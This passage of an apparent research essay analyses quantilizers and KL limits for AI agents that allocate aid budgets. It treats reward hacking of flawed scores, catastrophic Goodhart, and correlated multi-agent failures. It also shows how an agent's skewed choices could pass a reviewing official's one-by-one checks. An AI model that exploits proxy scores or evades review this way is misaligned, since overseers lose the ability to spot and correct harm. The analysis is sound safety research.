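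The sign of ρ can depend on whether soil animals have good or bad lives. In Grilo's original estimates, the health-policy fund does more for people per dollar than GiveWell's charities and also adds more farmland. If that pattern holds widely and farmland reduces the number of soil animals, H and B rise together when those animals have bad lives and move in opposite directions when they have good ones. If the agent changed its view of whether nematodes have good lives, a gain of 0.82 for people could then become a loss of 0.78.

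Every budget the agent chooses comes from the record, so an official who reviewed the choices one by one would see normal budgets, such as a clinic in one case and a road in another. The official would notice a pattern only by comparing many choices with the budgets the agent passed over. Nearly all the chosen budgets would use unusually large amounts of farmland (or unusually small amounts, if the agent thinks soil animals have good lives). The agent would have picked the clinic mainly because growing its patients' food affects worms, even though the people who first proposed it wanted to treat the sick.

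Real side effects probably don't follow a bell curve. Grilo's estimates for the five programmes with land effects differ by a factor of nearly 90, and a few extreme projects could account for most of the top 1%. That would probably make the selection even less sensitive to what happens to people.

### Leaving the side effects out

The obvious fix is to drop B from the score. In the model, this restores the full gain of 2.67 for people for any value of ρ, and many people would see nothing wrong with it. One commenter on Grilo's 2025 post wrote that his concern for animals comes from the heart and doesn't extend to nematodes, and that no text could change this.

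Wladimir Alonso of the Welfare Footprint Institute, which measures how long farmed animals spend in pain, objected on more theoretical grounds. He sees little biological reason to think that ants or nematodes can suffer intensely. He also rejects adding up mild and severe pain on one scale, because nobody knows how many hours of annoyance equal an hour of agony, and a large total of mild discomfort can hide the severe suffering he thinks matters most. His institute therefore reports the time spent at each level of pain separately. Grilo replied that, as a classical utilitarian, he is indifferent between preventing one animal-year of suffering and a billion animal-years at a billionth of the intensity.

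Leaving the side effects out of the score is right if Alonso is correct, but it loses a lot of value if Grilo is. In the model with ρ = 0, a quantilizer that counts B raises it by about 267, while one that ignores B gives up that increase to gain 2.64 for people. With ρ = −0.3, choosing by H alone makes small animals worse off by 80. An impartial designer who drops B lets people count for far more than other animals, which the impartial score was supposed to prevent.

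Choosing which effects to ignore is also hard. If the agent ignored every side effect, it would not count the people made ill by a power station's smoke. Ignoring only side effects on small animals would mean counting the mites that an insect charity helps on purpose, but not the far larger number that a farm subsidy kills by accident. To be consistent, the designer would have to stop counting small animals altogether, and the agent would then assign no value to even an effective insect charity.

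Excluding only the simplest animals doesn't solve the problem. Grilo replied to the commenter who didn't care about nematodes by asking about ants and termites. If those are the only soil animals that count and the exponent is 0.19, the cage-free and broiler campaigns become harmful, because he estimates that farmland has more termites than the land it replaces. The health-policy fund still ranks far above both campaigns.

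Another commenter, tlevin, thought the results were so sensitive to the assumptions that donors should pay for research, or save their money until somebody has done it, instead of funding whatever has the highest average estimate. Grilo agreed that research would be better. He had asked three organisations about it, offering $3,000 of his own, but only one had replied, saying that Alonso was working on a related review. A quantilizer would also have trouble finding such a project. If its score leaves out soil animals, it has no reason to study them. Even if the score includes them, the research has almost no base probability, because hardly anyone has ever budgeted for it.

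## What the cost bound guarantees, and what it does not

Even when side effects on mites decide which budgets an agent keeps, a quantilizer can't choose any budget more than 1/q times as often as people do. For every allocation a, its probability Q(a) and the base probability γ(a) satisfy

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Let C(a) be the cost of allocation a, meaning any harm that the score leaves out or misjudges. Cost is never below zero, so we can multiply both sides by C(a) and add up over all allocations:

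Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)C(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's expected cost, which completes the proof. For a single decision, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected cost of the human choices it draws on, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times. The designer doesn't need to know which allocations are harmful. According to *Embedded Agency*, this is part of the method's appeal, because a designer can treat a class of actions as safe without trusting any single action in it.

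The proof fails if cost can be negative. Suppose half the budgets in a record do one unit of harm and the other half do one unit of good. If the designer counts good as negative harm, the average cost is zero, so the bound is zero for any q. But if the score ranks the harmful half at the top, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 does one unit of harm every time. If the designer counts only the harm, the average cost is 0.5, and the bound correctly gives a ceiling of 1.

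The ceiling also depends on the base distribution the agent uses, which may be an imitator's guess at what people do. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent and people can both have a very small KL divergence from the same imitator while the agent's KL divergence from people is infinite. This happens when people never take some action and the imitator gives it a small probability. If an imitator gives a 1 in 10,000 chance to a budget that people would never choose, and that budget would lose a million years of healthy life, the imitator's average loss is 100 years higher than people's. At q = 0.01, this raises the ceiling by 10,000 years.

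### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that if a designer knows only the average cost of the base distribution, no rule with the same worst-case guarantee gets a higher expected score than quantilizing.

Suppose a rule makes some allocation t times as likely as people make it. All the cost in the record might come from that one allocation, and then the rule's expected cost would be t times the base's. A rule's expected cost is therefore guaranteed to stay within 1/q times the base's only if the rule makes no allocation more than 1/q times as likely as people make it. A q-quantilizer gets the highest expected score within that limit by raising the probability of the best allocation to the limit, then that of the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

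Two agents with the same guarantee can have very different expected scores. In the record of 10,000 allocations, ten small-animal budgets score 100 each, 990 good ordinary budgets score 50 and the rest score 10. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected score of 50.5. Another agent might usually pick at random from the whole record and occasionally pick at random from the ten best budgets. To match the quantilizer's guarantee, it could pick from the ten best only about 0.9% of the time, and its expected score would be 14.8.

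Some agents add a bonus for human-like choices to the score and then take the option with the highest total. Such an agent always takes the same option. If that option appears once in a record of 10,000 choices, it becomes 10,000 times as likely as it was. Carey points out that the possible loss has no limit when the options form a continuum.

The result assumes the designer knows nothing about which choices would cause harm. A designer who knows that land clearances are riskier than clinics can do better by using that knowledge.

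### The money that small animals receive

The bound applies to any quantity that can't be negative, including the share of money that goes to small animals. In the running example, the average allocation gives them 0.08%, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 gives them at most 8% on average. It reaches that limit because all ten small-animal budgets are in the top 1%.

Once q is smaller than the average share, the limit exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. In the running example, the limit is 80% at q = 0.001, and spending reaches it, but at q = 0.0001 the limit is 800%. For American giving, the generous guess for invertebrate welfare was 0.0032% of donations, which would limit small animals to 0.32% of the money at q = 0.01. If conservation and pollinator schemes also count, we know only that the average share is below 4.0%, which gives a useless limit of 400% at the same q.

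People who agree with Sebo that small animals deserve much more would see this money as a benefit, and the theorem limits it all the same. People give small animals almost nothing, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can give them at most 100 times that amount.

### Harm to people

More people would recognise the cost if we measured it as the years of healthy life that people lose because of an allocation, compared with leaving the money unspent. An allocation that hurts nobody has a cost of zero. At q = 0.01, the expected loss is at most 100 times the average loss in the record.

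How worrying this is depends on how the losses are spread. If every allocation does a little harm, an expected loss of 100 times the average may still be tolerable. But suppose 9,999 of the 10,000 allocations hurt nobody and the last is a farm scheme that leads to a famine and the loss of a million years of healthy life. The average loss is 100 years, so the bound is 10,000. If the scheme ranks in the top 100, the agent picks it 1% of the time, and the expected loss reaches that bound.

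We have some reason to expect losses of this kind. Effective altruists often argue that the best ways of helping do orders of magnitude more good than the average. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, reply that the same arguments support a second heavy tail, of well-meant projects that do orders of magnitude more harm than useless or mildly harmful ones. For example, a project with an ambitious goal may crowd out a more competent team that would have reached it, and the harm is then as large as the success would have been. They also note that a project's effect is usually the product of many separate factors, which tends to make a few effects very extreme.

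On their account, a whole class of projects can therefore do more harm than good even if almost every project in it is beneficial. They say this could be true of foreign aid, food aid and billionaire philanthropy. Records of official aid and foundation grants are also among the most obvious ones for a quantilizer to use. Nobody appears to have measured how heavy the harmful tail is in either.

The average loss would be hard to measure. If one new budget in 20,000 leads to a disaster that costs a million years of healthy life, the average loss from such disasters is 50 years per budget, and the ceiling at q = 0.01 is 5,000 years. But about 61% of records of 10,000 budgets would contain no such disaster. A designer with one of those records would estimate the average loss from such disasters at zero, although a model trained on the record might still propose the kind of budget that causes one.

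The agent reaches the full factor of 100 only if all the harm comes from budgets in the top 1%. A score that counted only people would rank disasters towards the bottom, but an impartial score may not, because it also counts effects on animals, which can outweigh the harm to people. At Grilo's preferred exponent, if soil animals have bad lives, the benefit of farming two extra hectares of wild land for a year outweighs the loss of a million years of healthy human life.

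If side effects have nothing to do with how a budget affects people, the agent picks disasters about as often as people do. But the two may be correlated. Schemes that clear a lot of land affect the most soil animals, and they can also ruin the most people if they go wrong. An agent that thinks soil animals have bad lives would rank many of these schemes near the top.

### The gap between the score and considered moral value

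Designers may also want a guarantee about an allocation's considered moral value, meaning the value people would give it after careful thought. Carey studied when a quantilizer can offer one. He splits the true value of an option into two parts,

V(a) = U(a) + I(a),

where U is the score and I is the value that the score omits. I is negative when the score rates an option too highly and positive when it rates the option too low. Carey assumes that I averages at least −k over the base distribution. The thought is that people may forget to put something into the score, but if it matters, they still allow for it in what they do.

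That assumption is not enough for a quantilizer. The best guarantee also depends on how far I can go in each direction. In the table, M stands for a known limit on that distance.

| Limit on the omitted value | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above M | A quantilizer | Expected score − k/q − M(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −M, no upper limit | A maximizer or an imitator | Highest score − M, or average score − k |
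| No limit in either direction | An imitator | Average score − k |

The formula for the quantilizer follows from the cost bound. If I never exceeds M, then M − I is never negative, so it counts as a cost. Its average is at most M + k in the base distribution, and therefore at most (M + k)/q for the quantilizer. Rearranging this gives the formula. If M is zero, meaning the score never rates anything too low, the guarantee is the expected score minus k/q, as before.

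Without an upper limit on I, huge errors in the record can cancel out and so escape notice. Suppose the score overrates one budget in the top 100 by a billion and underrates one outside the top 100 by a billion. An imitator picks each of these budgets one time in 10,000, so the errors cancel and its average error is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks the overrated budget 1% of the time and never picks the underrated one, so on average it gets ten million less than its score suggests. Larger errors increase this loss without limit. Carey proves that the same construction works against every rule except exact imitation.

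Nobody seems to have applied these theorems to side effects on small animals, but Grilo's estimates make a rough calculation possible. Suppose people decide after careful thought that soil animals don't count. Grilo estimates that the health-policy fund produces 70,600 years of healthy life per dollar, nearly all of it from the effect of extra farmland on soil animals, so the fund's score is too high by about that much. A conservation grant's score would be too low by a similar amount if each dollar kept an equally large area wild. M is then about 70,600. Even if all the errors in the record cancel, so that k is zero, the guaranteed value for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is its expected score minus 99 × 70,600. The expected score can hardly exceed 70,600, so the guaranteed value is at best about −6.9 million years of healthy life per dollar. For comparison, the largest benefit to people in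 Grilo's table is 0.148 years per dollar.

Side effects might instead all run in the same direction. If every budget in the record adds farmland, the score overrates all of them and M can be zero. But k is then the average side effect in the record. If that average is 1,000 years per dollar, k/q is 100,000. The quantilizer's expected score is also high because it includes the same side effects, which offsets part of this deduction. If the top 1% of budgets account for half of all the side effects in the record, the guaranteed value is still about −50,000 years per dollar. The guarantee becomes informative only if almost all the side effects come from the budgets that the agent keeps.

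Dropping side effects from the score doesn't improve the guarantee. If they matter, the score now omits them, and the omitted value is just as large. Even at an exponent of 1, which gives soil animals very little weight, Grilo estimates the side effects of GiveWell's charities at about 0.5 years per dollar. If that were the average harm in the record, the deduction at q = 0.01 would be about 50 years per dollar.

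A designer would not need to know M if they could count only overestimates as a cost. The original bound then holds however much the score underrates other budgets. But the designer has to know the average overestimate, and with side effects of this size, that average would again be hundreds or thousands of years per dollar.

According to MIRI, Taylor herself showed a related weakness in ordinary quantilizers, which behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If a road's effects on worms count for far more than its effects on drivers, most ordinary budgets fit that description.

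An imitator keeps its guarantee in all these cases because it does exactly as well as people do, whichever moral theory is right. The limits on money for small animals and on harm to people also hold, because these quantities never fall below zero and the limits don't depend on the score being right.

### What happened in experiments

A quantilizer with a weak guarantee can still do well. In Carey's experiments, quantilizers beat the optimizers on every task, though they clearly beat imitation only with the hopping robot. Carey made the 901 driving attempts himself, and he and a student volunteer made the 3,835 hopping attempts. The 380 pinball games came from an existing collection.

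The theory had pointed to pinball instead, the only task that met the condition for a guarantee. The omitted value there was a penalty for trapping the ball, so it could never be above zero. The hopping task had no such limit. But when people controlled the robot, attempts with more forward lean, which the flawed reward measured, also tended to go better. The top 1% of attempts by that reward, about 38, were therefore good examples to copy.

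The theorems also assume that the agent knows the base distribution and samples from it exactly. Carey's agents were neural networks that learned from a limited number of attempts, so they could fall short of the guarantee. The settings are also in some doubt, because the paper's description of its methods gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5 for q, while the results include q = 0.1 and 0.01, and the one clear win over imitation was at 0.01.

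The hopping result suggests checking whether the highest-scoring budget allocations in a record are also better by other standards. When unrelated side effects on soil animals decide the ranking, the top 1% of allocations are hardly better for people than the rest.

### Limiting the average change instead

A KL limit, the usual choice for language models, caps only the average change in probabilities. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyses models trained with automatic checkers, explains that a KL penalty limits how much a model's behaviour changes but not in which direction. The penalty keeps the chance of cheating the checker low only if the original model was unlikely to cheat and the permitted KL divergence is small.

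Even a small permitted divergence lets an agent choose rare budgets far more often than people do. If it may diverge by only 0.1 nats from the record of 10,000 allocations, it can pick one of the ten small-animal budgets about 3.7% of the time, or 37 times as often as people do. A quantilizer with the same divergence has q = 0.90 and picks one of those budgets 0.11% of the time.

The problem gets worse when scores have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that an agent can then reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base distribution in KL divergence, by giving extreme scores slightly more probability. Suppose the chance that a budget scores above t is 1/t². The average score in the record is then 2, and one budget in a trillion scores above a million.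 An agent that raises this chance to one in 10,000 adds at least 100 to its average score. It makes these budgets 100 million times likelier, but its KL divergence from the base distribution is only about 0.0017 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of 4.6 nats, yet it can raise the chance only to one in ten billion.

If the extreme scores come from errors and true value has a lighter tail, the agent's average score can grow without limit while the true value of its choices ends up no higher than that of the base distribution. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law about measures that become targets. If the errors instead have a light tail and are independent of true value, weakening the KL penalty can raise true value without limit.

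A quantilizer is vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors too. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random from all options scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does once q fixes the threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail, the true value of the agent's choices falls back to the base average as the threshold rises.

For example, suppose true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors follow the same bell curve, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 raises true value by 1.88, and one with q = 0.0001 raises it by 2.80. If the chance of an error above t is instead 1/t², the gains fall to about 0.20 and 0.02. The cost bound would still limit the harm, but the agent would do little more good than an imitator.

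These results assume that the errors are independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. They show that it isn't enough for the errors to average zero among options of equal true value. If the errors are large for mediocre options and absent for excellent ones, almost all the highest-scoring options are mediocre ones with large positive errors.

They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for text with unusually high scores found little to exploit. An agent that used the best example 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from the base model and raise its average reward by less than 0.03.

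Scores for insect welfare seem much more likely to have heavy tails, because they are products of several uncertain numbers. Products of many independent factors tend to follow a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed. A finite record of budgets has a highest score, so strictly it can't have a heavy tail. But if that score is millions of times the average, an agent with a KL limit will behave much as it would if the tail were heavy.

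Designers could cap the score to remove the tail. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can go wrong when the true values are heavy-tailed too. For instance, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses. Similarly, if insects matter as much as the uncapped score implies, a capped score would leave out most of what is at stake. Capping makes almost no difference to a quantilizer unless it creates ties, because a quantilizer uses only the order of the scores.

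Another remedy is to measure distance differently. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) compares KL with other Rényi divergences. The quantilizer limits the Rényi divergence of infinite order. In the paper's simulations with heavy-tailed rewards and a KL limit, true reward at first rose with the flawed reward, then fell. With limits on higher-order Rényi divergences, which are closer to the quantilizer's limit, the two rewards rose together more consistently.

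A different approach gives a guarantee when the designer knows how strongly the score correlates with true value. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the chi-squared divergence, which depends on how many times likelier the agent makes each option, averaged over its choices. If r is the correlation under the base distribution, with r above zero, and we measure each gain in standard deviations, then

gain in true value ≥ (1/r) × [gain in score − √((1 − r²) × divergence)].

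A quantilizer makes each kept option 1/q times as likely, so its chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1, or 99 at q = 0.01. If scores follow a bell curve, it gains 2.67 standard deviations in score. With these numbers, the formula guarantees that the quantilizer beats the base distribution only if r, the correlation between the score and human welfare, is above 0.96. In the model where side effects vary 100 times as much as effects on people and are unrelated to them, r is about 0.01. The formula then allows human welfare to fall by more than 700 standard deviations, although in that model it rises by 0.03 standard deviations.

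*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, describes how the earlier method turns the guarantee into a training penalty. The penalty gets heavier as the correlation weakens, which encourages the agent to stay closer to the base distribution. With a correlation of 0.01, the penalty would be close to its maximum.

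## What happens when many allocations are made this way

The cost bound covers one choice at a time, but a foundation makes hundreds of grants a year, a finance ministry writes a new budget every year, and several funders might run quantilizers that use the same score. Over many choices, the guarantee depends on whether the harm adds up from one choice to the next or comes from how the choices combine.

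### Costs that add up

The average total given to small animals grows in proportion to the number of equal-sized grants. With the invented record of 10,000 budgets, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives these animals 0.8% on average, ten times what people give. Over 1,000 grants of $1 million each, they get $8 million on average, compared with $800,000 from people. The ratio would still be ten after a million grants, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

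Over many grants, though, the outcome depends less on luck. A single grant has a 99% chance of giving small animals nothing. Over 1,000 grants, the agent picks about ten small-animal budgets and has roughly a one in 23,000 chance of picking none. A foundation that objects to any spending on insects would therefore see some almost every year.

### Costs that depend on the combination

Suppose ten funders pay for the same rural health service, which can survive losing a few of them but closes if all ten leave in the same year. If each independently has a 10% chance of leaving that year, the chance that all ten leave is one in ten billion. If each funder instead lets a quantilizer with q = 0.1 decide, and leaving scores higher than staying, each quantilizer's top 10% consists entirely of decisions to leave, so the service is certain to close. Each quantilizer makes its funder ten times as likely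 to leave, which the bound allows, but together they make closure ten billion times as likely.

The general rule for n agents that draw independently is

Q(a₁) × … × Q(aₙ) ≤ γ(a₁) × … × γ(aₙ) / qⁿ.

The expected cost of a combination of n allocations can be up to (1/q)ⁿ times what it would be if n people chose independently. At q = 0.1, the factor is 100 for two funders and 100,000 for five.

Human funders want different things, so they seldom all leave at once. A church mission may stay for its congregation, an aid ministry may leave after an election, and a company foundation may follow the company's factories. A coup or a recession can still drive them all away together. Ten agents that share a score lose most of the protection that different goals provide, because one change in the score reorders the options for all of them. If they all changed their minds about whether nematodes have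 good lives, clinics whose patients need new farmland could fall from the top of every ranking to the bottom on the same day. If just three of the agents used a score that counted only people and ranked staying first, they would stay and the service would survive.

Funders also watch one another, and a funder that sees the other nine leave may stay because it is the last. If last funders always stayed, the service would never close under human control, and the factor of ten billion would no longer limit how much likelier the agents make closure. Agents can keep some of this protection by deciding in turn, each with a base distribution that depends on what the others have done. If people leave only one time in 1,000 when they are the last funder, an agent with q = 0.1 in that position leaves at most 1% of the time.

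Taylor recognised this problem. According to MIRI's summary of her work, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One of her examples is a stock-trading AI that buys or sells one share every minute, where people would do either with equal probability. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes runs the result as a program. Some sequence of trades would be the code for a dangerous AI. An agent that always produced this sequence would make each trade only twice as likely as people do, but the whole sequence 2^1,000,000 times as likely.

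A quantilizer that treats each trade separately would not produce such a program, because it has no reason to aim for one. Taylor thought that quantilizing choices independently is usually safe, and asked whether a weaker condition on costs could allow it while excluding cases like this one. The health service is a more worrying case than the trades because the closure can happen without anyone aiming for it, as long as the agents agree on which option scores highest.

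### One budget at a time, or the whole plan

An agent can avoid the factor of (1/q)ⁿ by treating all its choices as one. It draws whole plans from the base distribution, ranks them by total score, and picks from the top fraction q. The ordinary bound then applies to the whole plan, so the expected harm from how its choices combine is at most 1/q times the expected harm from such combinations in people's plans.

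Taylor illustrates the difference with a two-round game in which a player names a number between 0 and 1 each round and scores that number. People name every number with equal probability. An agent that quantilizes each round separately at q = 0.125 always names numbers above 0.875, which people do in both rounds one time in 64. An agent that quantilizes the pair at the same q picks any two numbers that add up to at least 1.5, which people do one time in eight. The first agent can therefore cause up to 64 times as much harm as people do, and the second up to eight times as much. The first agent also scores higher, averaging 1.875 against 1.67.

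For budgets, the difference can be much larger. Suppose an agent draws ten annual budgets from the invented record, where one budget in 1,000 is a small-animal budget, and the score ranks ten-year plans by how many small-animal budgets they contain. People choosing each year's budget independently would pick small-animal budgets all ten years in only one decade out of 10^30.

| q | Small animals' share, each year quantilized | Small animals' share, whole plan quantilized | Chance of ten small-animal budgets in a row, each year quantilized |
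|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 10^-20 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 8% | 10^-10 |
| 0.001 | 80% | 8.4% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 80% | 11.6% | 100% |

At q = 0.001, the agent that chooses year by year picks a small-animal budget every year. The agent that chooses a whole plan at once nearly always picks one with a single small-animal budget, because plans with two are so rare that they make up only 4.5% of the top 0.1%.

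The whole-plan agent gets a lower score in exchange for its stronger guarantee. If each year's score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, quantilizing each year at q = 0.1 raises the ten-year total by 17.5 on average, while quantilizing the whole plan at the same q raises it by 5.5. To match the 17.5, the whole-plan agent would need a q of about one in 26 million. The resulting factor of 26 million is a very weak guarantee, but it is still almost 400 times stronger than the factor of ten billion from quantilizing each year at q = 0.1. An agent that chooses year by year could also limit the ten-year factor to 10 by using q = 0.79 each year, but it would then gain only 3.6 on average.

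Records of whole plans are also scarce. The OECD's members have published perhaps a hundred ten-year runs of national budgets between them, so an agent with q = 0.01 would have only one to copy. An agent that fixes ten years of spending in advance also can't respond to an epidemic in year three. To do that, it needs a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation that might arise.

### Kosoy's extension to policies

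Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended quantilization to policies. In her model, the world has a finite number of states, and the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty that is never below zero. The designer knows only that the average penalty under people's own policy is at most η. The agent then looks for the policy with the best worst-case guarantee.

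She proved that a policy's guaranteed value is

average reward − η × (largest ratio of the agent's time in a state to people's time in it).

Later years count for less in this measure of time if the agent discounts the future. If people leave a district without a clinic in 1% of years and the agent's policy does so in 20%, the ratio for that state is 20. The agent then has to subtract at least 20η because, as with a single choice, all the hidden harm might lie in the state with the highest ratio.

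Kosoy also showed that some policy with the best guarantee depends only on the current state and the date, or on the state alone if the discount rate is constant. This policy may have to choose at random, which an ordinary maximizer in the same world never needs to do. A computer can find the policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so she concludes that quantilizing is not qualitatively harder than maximizing.

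All of this assumes that each year's penalty depends only on the state in that year, and that the total penalty is a weighted sum of the yearly ones. Kosoy describes this as assuming that the penalties are independent, though chance events in one year can still affect the next.

Spending on insects meets the assumption, because this year's amount is the same whatever happened last year. The harm from closing a clinic may not meet it. Patients might manage for one year, but by the tenth year of closure the nurses have moved away and the building has decayed, so the harm in that year depends on the previous nine.

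A designer can fix this by making the number of years since the clinic closed part of the state. Suppose the clinic has been closed for at least ten years in one year out of 10,000 under people's policy, and in one out of 100 under the agent's. The ratio is then 100, and the guarantee weakens accordingly. But the designer has to think of this in advance, and the original bound was attractive because nobody had to know where the harm was. A state that recorded every past budget would cover all combinations, but it would bring back the problem of whole plans, because people have lived through very few complete histories.

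Annual budgets fit the model poorly in other ways too. The agent has to know how its actions change the world and how often people would take each one. Kosoy left for later work the cases where the agent doesn't understand the world or can observe only part of it. No ministry can predict how a farm subsidy will change the number of mites. The model also has a single agent and treats other funders as part of its environment. If nine funders have already switched to quantilizers, the guarantee for the tenth is relative to what a person would do in a world those nine have changed.

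### When the AI's choices enter the record

Agents can also affect one another through the record of past grants. Foundations publish their grants, and a designer who updates the base distribution every few years will collect the AI's along with everyone else's. No published work seems to trace this process for budgets, so we use a simple model in which small-animal budgets always rank first.

If the AI's choices become the whole of the next record, p grows by a factor of 1/q each round until it reaches 100%. At q = 0.1, p rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, 1%, 10% and then 100% in four rounds. The top tenth of a top tenth is a top hundredth, so four rounds at q = 0.1 have the same effect as one at q = 0.0001. The agent meets its cost bound relative to the latest record in every round, but after four rounds the factor relative to the people who made the first record is 10,000.

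Mixing in human choices slows this growth. Suppose the AI supplies a fifth of each new record. If people imitate what they see, the other four fifths have the same p as the previous record, and p grows by a factor of 0.8 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 each round. If people ignore the AI, the other four fifths keep the original p of 0.01%.

| Round | AI makes the whole record | AI makes a fifth, people imitate the record | AI makes a fifth, people don't change |
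|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 100% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 100% | 13% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 56% | 18% |

When people imitate the record, p passes 10% in the seventh round, and from then on the AI picks a small-animal budget every time. When people don't change, reaching that point takes ten rounds, and p levels off at 20%, the AI's share of the record.

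If people's own choices don't change, the growth also stops when the AI's share of the record is smaller than q. With a share of 5% at q = 0.1, p never rises above 0.019%, just under double its original value. If people imitate the record, no share is small enough to stop the growth. Even with a share of 1%, p grows by 9% a round and reaches 10% after about 80 rounds.

The closest published results concern image generators. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) studies a model that produces K images at a time. Users pick a favourite from each set, and the next version trains on the favourites. The paper proves that if the model trains on nothing else, its average reward rises to the highest level that the first version could reach, and the variation in reward disappears. No image can become more than K times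 as likely in one round, so K plays the same role as 1/q. If each round also includes a fixed proportion of real images, the reward still rises above its starting level, but the model's KL divergence from the original stays bounded.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes a related experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A model that retrained on preferred images produced more and more aeroplanes, the best-liked class. Image quality didn't fall much, so someone who looked at the images one by one could easily have missed the change. The experiments also included an attacker who tampered with the selection. Adding real photographs pulled the model back towards the real mix, but a limited number was not enough to defend it. In budgeting, the equivalent of the attacker would be a lobby group that influences which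 of the AI's grants enter the public database.

Alternating between imitation and optimization is a common way to train AI systems. *When to use quantilization* warns that such schemes can converge on one fixed action. A designer who keeps adding the AI's choices to the record would be using such a scheme, perhaps without realising it.

One remedy is to leave the AI's choices out of the record. Somebody has to label them, which is hard when an official edits a grant that an AI drafted. The remedy also works only partly if people imitate the AI. In the model where people copy the published mix of grants, deleting the AI's grants, a fifth of the total, from the record slows the growth of small-animal budgets from 2.8 times a round to about 1.9 times. Growth continues because the remaining human choices reflect what the AI chose earlier. Small-animal budgets then pass 10% of published grants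 in the eleventh round instead of the seventh.

Freezing the record at a date before the AI made any choices works even then, since p can't change. But the moral views and programmes in the record go out of date. A vaccine that arrives after the freeze has a base probability of zero, so the agent will never fund it. A designer could add the vaccine by hand, but would have to guess how often people would have funded it, and make a similar guess for any new way of helping insects.

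## Whether past human choices deserve this authority

If a designer fixes the record of past choices, the agent stays tied to the moral views of the people in it. Britain did not ban its slave trade until 1807 or pass a national law against cruelty to cattle until 1822. Suppose an agent draws on a British record from 1800 in which one spending proposal in 10,000 would buy enslaved people their freedom. Its score counts their welfare equally and ranks those proposals first. With q = 0.01, the agent picks one of them 1% of the time, a hundred times as often as people did, while a maximizer with the same score would pick one every time. The p/q limit restricts spending on freeing enslaved people in the same way as spending on insects, because it depends on how rarely people proposed something and not on why.

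When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it voted £20 million to compensate the slave owners. No earlier budget had a payment like this, so an agent that copied whole budgets could not have chosen it at any q.

Critics think the neglect of small animals in today's record of choices is a similar fault. Defenders of the record think ideas that hardly anyone proposes are usually bad.

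### The case against the record

Sebo expects some correct moral conclusions to seem implausible to us because of self-interest, speciesism (prejudice in favour of our own species), status quo bias (a preference for how things already are) and scope insensitivity. All four would lower p. People decide where the money goes and receive nearly all of it, and status quo bias makes them less likely to change that.

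But the four biases don't all call for the same correction. When asked directly, most people say that aid should rise with the number of victims, so correcting for scope insensitivity brings the record closer to what donors endorse. The preference for humans over animals grew stronger when experimenters prompted people to deliberate, so removing it would mean overruling them. Status quo bias would make people resist good and bad changes alike, so their resistance to funding insects is weak evidence about whether they should fund them.

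Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives a more general reason to be suspicious of past choices. He argues that nearly every past society unknowingly committed a moral catastrophe, by which he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, but they crucified people and kept slaves. Williams admits that he is not a historian and is mostly giving his impression, but he thinks it would be naive to assume that ours is the first generation to get everything right.

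*Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020), a blog post on the same theme, reports the philosopher Michael Huemer's view that the decline of slavery and torture shows people moving towards objectively correct values. The post concludes that if people are still improving, they probably haven't yet noticed some of what they do wrong. This makes moral progress a weaker reason to trust modern choices than it first seems.

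Williams also argues from probability. Suppose we are 95% confident that each of 15 independent practices, such as our prison policy or our response to world poverty, is not a catastrophe. The chance that none of them is a catastrophe is then 0.95^15, or about 46%. He considers this estimate generous to us, since a full list would be longer and we should be less confident about some of the items.

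Neither argument shows that the neglect of insects is one of the mistakes. If it is one of those 15 practices, learning that at least one is catastrophic raises its probability of being catastrophic only from 5% to about 9%. Williams also stresses that a society can err in opposite directions on the same question. Our descendants might be appalled that we ignored insects, or that we let children die while we paid for research on mites. His historical examples do point toward the first error, because most of them involve people whom a society left out. But anyone who looked could see that slaves suffered, whereas nobody knows whether mites can suffer.

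His history does weaken the guarantees that depend on people's good sense. The guarantee in *When to use quantilization* depends on people writing scores that account for the mistakes they often make. Slave owners harmed slaves every day and would have left the slaves' welfare out of any score they wrote. Taylor's worry, in the abstract that MIRI published, was about scores that omit things the operators care about, and the slaves were not the operators. An impartial score would count the slaves, but the base distribution would still come from their owners' choices.

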